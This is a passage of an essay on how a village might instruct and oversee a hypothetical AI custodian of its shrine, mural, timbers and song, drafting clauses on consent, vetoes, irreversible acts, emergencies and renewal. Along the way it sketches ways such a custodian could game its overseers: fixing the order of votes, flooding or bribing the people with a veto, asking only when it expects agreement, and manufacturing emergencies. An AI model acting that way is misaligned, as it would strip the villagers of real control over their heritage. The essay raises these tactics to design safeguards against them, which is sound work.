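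Indigenous groups have also written the CARE principles for data about their communities: collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility and ethics. Xanthaki recommends following them together with the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. The two sets can conflict. An archive that fully met the FAIR principles would make the carpenters' private verse easy for strangers to find and copy, while authority to control would let the carpenters keep it out. Control should probably come first for anything private, because the carpenters can release the verse later but can't recall copies.

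*Beyond Bias* (Prasad, Singh and Simmons, 2026) describes a project that tried to give people more control over how AI systems represent their culture. The project held nine workshops with more than 200 participants and 24 organisations. When participants asked existing image models for Mughal miniatures, a style of small, detailed Indian painting, they often got generic royal palaces. They collected their own images, used them to adapt a model, and felt that the results captured more of what mattered. Their comments also led to changes in the software between workshops.

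At one workshop, participants could choose whether to share their datasets publicly and let developers train future models on them. This gave them a practical form of authority to control, but it worked partly because they had made the datasets themselves. A recording of forty singers would need some form of joint consent. The participants also still relied on commercial models whose training data they could not inspect, so they could add to what a model had learned without knowing what was already there.

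The state has a weaker claim than the village to decide what the song should be, especially if an earlier government punished children for speaking the village's language. Xanthaki points out that state bodies can use digitisation to centralise control over heritage and push aside the people closest to it. But a village can also treat its own members unfairly. If the council barred women from singing, the women would need a court or another outside body to appeal to.

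Humanity has an interest in cultural variety, and the UNESCO expert group on AI and culture feared that algorithms would reduce it. That interest is a good reason for outsiders to help pay for singing lessons, but a poor reason to overrule the singers, who would then have to keep up a tradition for other people's benefit.

Future people cannot say what they want, so a custodian that speaks for them has to predict it. If 300 people live in the village now and the custodian gives equal weight to each of the next twenty generations, its predictions about 6,000 people will outweigh the wishes of everyone alive. Under Xanthaki's more modest approach, governments should fund archives that last, and communities should keep their role in deciding how people use them. The village could also ask somebody to argue for future villagers at meetings, without giving that person extra votes.

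### When the village disagrees with itself

Putting the community first doesn't help much when its members disagree. In 1987, young Aboriginal people in the Kimberley region of Western Australia repainted several rock-art sites under a government-funded employment scheme. David Mowaljarlai, a Ngarinyin elder, defended this as part of a long custom of renewing the images. Some other local Aboriginal people objected, as did outsiders who thought the old paintings belonged to everyone. Whether "the community" gave permission could have depended on which members were asked.

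A vote may not solve the problem either. Suppose that the village has three groups of equal size, with these preferences for the mural:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopkeepers | Repaint it | Glue the old paint | Let it fade |
| Elders | Glue the old paint | Let it fade | Repaint it |
| Carpenters | Let it fade | Repaint it | Glue the old paint |

The carpenters would most like to let the mural fade, so that they can work without worrying about it. They would accept repainting, because a painter could redo the mural after each renewal, but they fear that gluing the old paint in place would end their custom. Two of the three groups prefer repainting to gluing, two prefer gluing to fading, and two prefer fading to repainting, so whichever option is chosen, two groups would prefer another.

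If the meeting first votes between gluing and fading, gluing wins and then loses to repainting. If it starts with repainting and gluing, fading wins in the end, and if it starts with fading and repainting, gluing does. A custodian that chose the order of the votes could get any outcome it liked, and everyone would think the process had been fair, so somebody else should run the meeting.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use a related result in economics to argue that individual preferences alone cannot settle what a society should value, so people have to judge that together. The villagers, for example, would have to discuss whether the carpenters' fears were justified, and perhaps find a way to protect both the paint and the custom. The song is an easier case, because two groups can each sing their own version.

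### A draft instruction

The village could give its custodian an instruction like this:

1. Before you change anything, make a full record of the shrine, leaving out whatever the carpenters or singers want to keep private. Store it where you cannot alter it.
2. Follow the villagers' written statement of what they value about the shrine. Where it records a disagreement, do not settle it yourself.
3. For the mural, keep the wall dry and secure loose flakes, but add no paint and remove none. For the timbers, buy what the carpenters ask for, and let them decide when and how to renew the frame. For the song, pay for teaching and travel if the singers ask, but never choose, correct or write a verse.
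4. Get written consent before any act that nobody could fully undo, and treat a series of small acts as one. Warn the village if waiting would also cause a permanent loss.
5. The mural's keeper, the head carpenter and two singers, one old and one young, may each stop your work on their part of the shrine without giving a reason. If you need consent and nobody answers, the answer is no. These refusals bind you but do not bind the villagers.
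6. Stop work after five years unless a village meeting that you did not organise renews this instruction. Leave the village to care for the shrine without you for the year before that meeting.

The untouched record protects against the errors that AI systems gradually introduce when they edit files. It also gives villagers evidence from before the custodian could influence anyone's memory. But a teacher might use it to correct singers, and a custodian trying to make it complete might record too much. The village also has to keep paying for storage and copying, because file formats become obsolete and storage contracts expire.

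The statement of values keeps the custodian from choosing its own proxy. A custodian could still influence that choice by helping to write the statement and giving most space to whatever it finds easy to measure. A villager should write the statement, and include objections in the objectors' own words. The statement will also go out of date. Mackay describes a 1994 excavation of an early colonial neighbourhood in Sydney. Hundreds of volunteers helped, and the dig itself gave the site a public importance that no earlier statement could have recorded.

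Separate rules stop the custodian from treating the song like a painting or the posts like relics, but they work less well where the things they cover overlap. If one figure in the procession is painted across a post, the custodian could classify the post as timber and have it replaced. The rules also conflict whenever the carpenters take the frame apart, because this cracks the plaster. No wording can settle whether the mural or the carpenters' work matters more, so the villagers need to decide well before each renewal is due. The mural's keeper can stop the custodian from working on the wall, but the fifth clause doesn't allow the keeper to use that power to stop the carpenters.

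The limit on irreversible acts keeps the custodian's mistakes from becoming permanent, even when it is confident. The limit also covers gluing flakes, which is never fully reversible, so the mural's keeper would have to approve a particular glue for a particular area. The clause counts small acts together because a custodian could otherwise try to avoid the limit by cleaning one square centimetre a day. The custodian could also do harm by doing nothing. If the last good teacher dies before anyone learns from her, the village loses what she knew for ever, so the clause also requires the custodian to warn of such losses.

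The main safeguard against a custodian that acts on its own authority is to name people who can refuse its requests, but this clause may be the easiest to game. The custodian could send the head carpenter so many trivial requests that he signs them all unread, or make him reluctant to refuse by giving his son a well-paid job. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that an AI system's willingness to seek human input might indicate that it shares people's goals, but they point out that a system could exploit this by asking only when it expects agreement or has little to lose. Someone should therefore check a random sample of the decisions the custodian made without asking.

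Economists distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to do so in practice. If the mural's keeper knows only what the custodian reports about the wall, the keeper's authority is mostly formal. A yearly visit from an independent conservator would help. Each named person also needs a deputy in case they fall ill or die.

The end date guards against lock-in and lets the village correct mistakes in any other clause. Xanthaki (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and creativity*, similarly calls for regular, inclusive evaluation of AI tools, the ability to revise them, and accessible remedies for people they harm. Xanthaki's case rests partly on the view that AI only imitates human creativity, but a highly inventive custodian would need at least as much checking. If the village no longer knows how to manage alone, it will renew the instruction whatever it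 thinks of the custodian, and the review can become meaningless. The year without the custodian keeps people in practice and shows them what they have forgotten. That year may also go badly, and the village might then renew the instruction only because of a poor harvest festival.

### What if the shrine falls down first?

All this consultation takes time, and the mural could be on the floor before the villagers finish talking. The instruction partly deals with this by letting the custodian do routine work, such as clearing gutters, without asking each time. But a storm could tear off part of the roof at night when the mural's keeper is in hospital and the deputy isn't answering the phone. The village would need a seventh clause:

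7. If a permanent loss is likely before anyone can answer, take the smallest step that would prevent it and that somebody could later undo. Keep calling the people responsible, stop if they refuse, and after a week remove anything you added unless they agree to keep it or removing it would be dangerous.

The custodian could then cover the hole with a tarpaulin and prop up the wall. The Burra Charter similarly allows new work that physically protects the fabric of places that people have not studied enough.

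An emergency rule also creates a loophole. Everything at the shrine is decaying, so a custodian could call almost any job urgent. It could even create an emergency by neglecting a gutter until the wall was soaked. The village could limit the rule to losses likely within three days, and hold an early review if the custodian used the rule twice in a year or could have foreseen the problem a month earlier.

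The clause should not cover recording. Xanthaki warns that people who rush to digitise heritage in a war or disaster may skip important questions while the people concerned are scattered and trying to survive. The digitisers' choices about what to record and how to describe it can then distort how others understand the heritage. If the last carpenter who knows the private verse is dying, the custodian may call his apprentices but should not record him.

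The hardest case is one in which only an irreversible treatment would work. If the wall is about to collapse, only resin would hold it, and nobody answers, the seventh clause requires the custodian to let it fall. The village could reduce this risk by listing in advance the permanent treatments it would accept, as patients sometimes do in case they lose consciousness, though that list will be incomplete too.

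For cases not on the list, the village has to choose between a custodian that will occasionally let a wall collapse and one that can make permanent changes whenever it judges them urgent. The stricter rule seems better for the shrine, because the villagers must live with whatever the custodian does and nobody can check its judgement in the middle of the night. A museum might reasonably choose the looser rule for waterlogged ship's timbers that no community claims and that will crumble if they dry out untreated.
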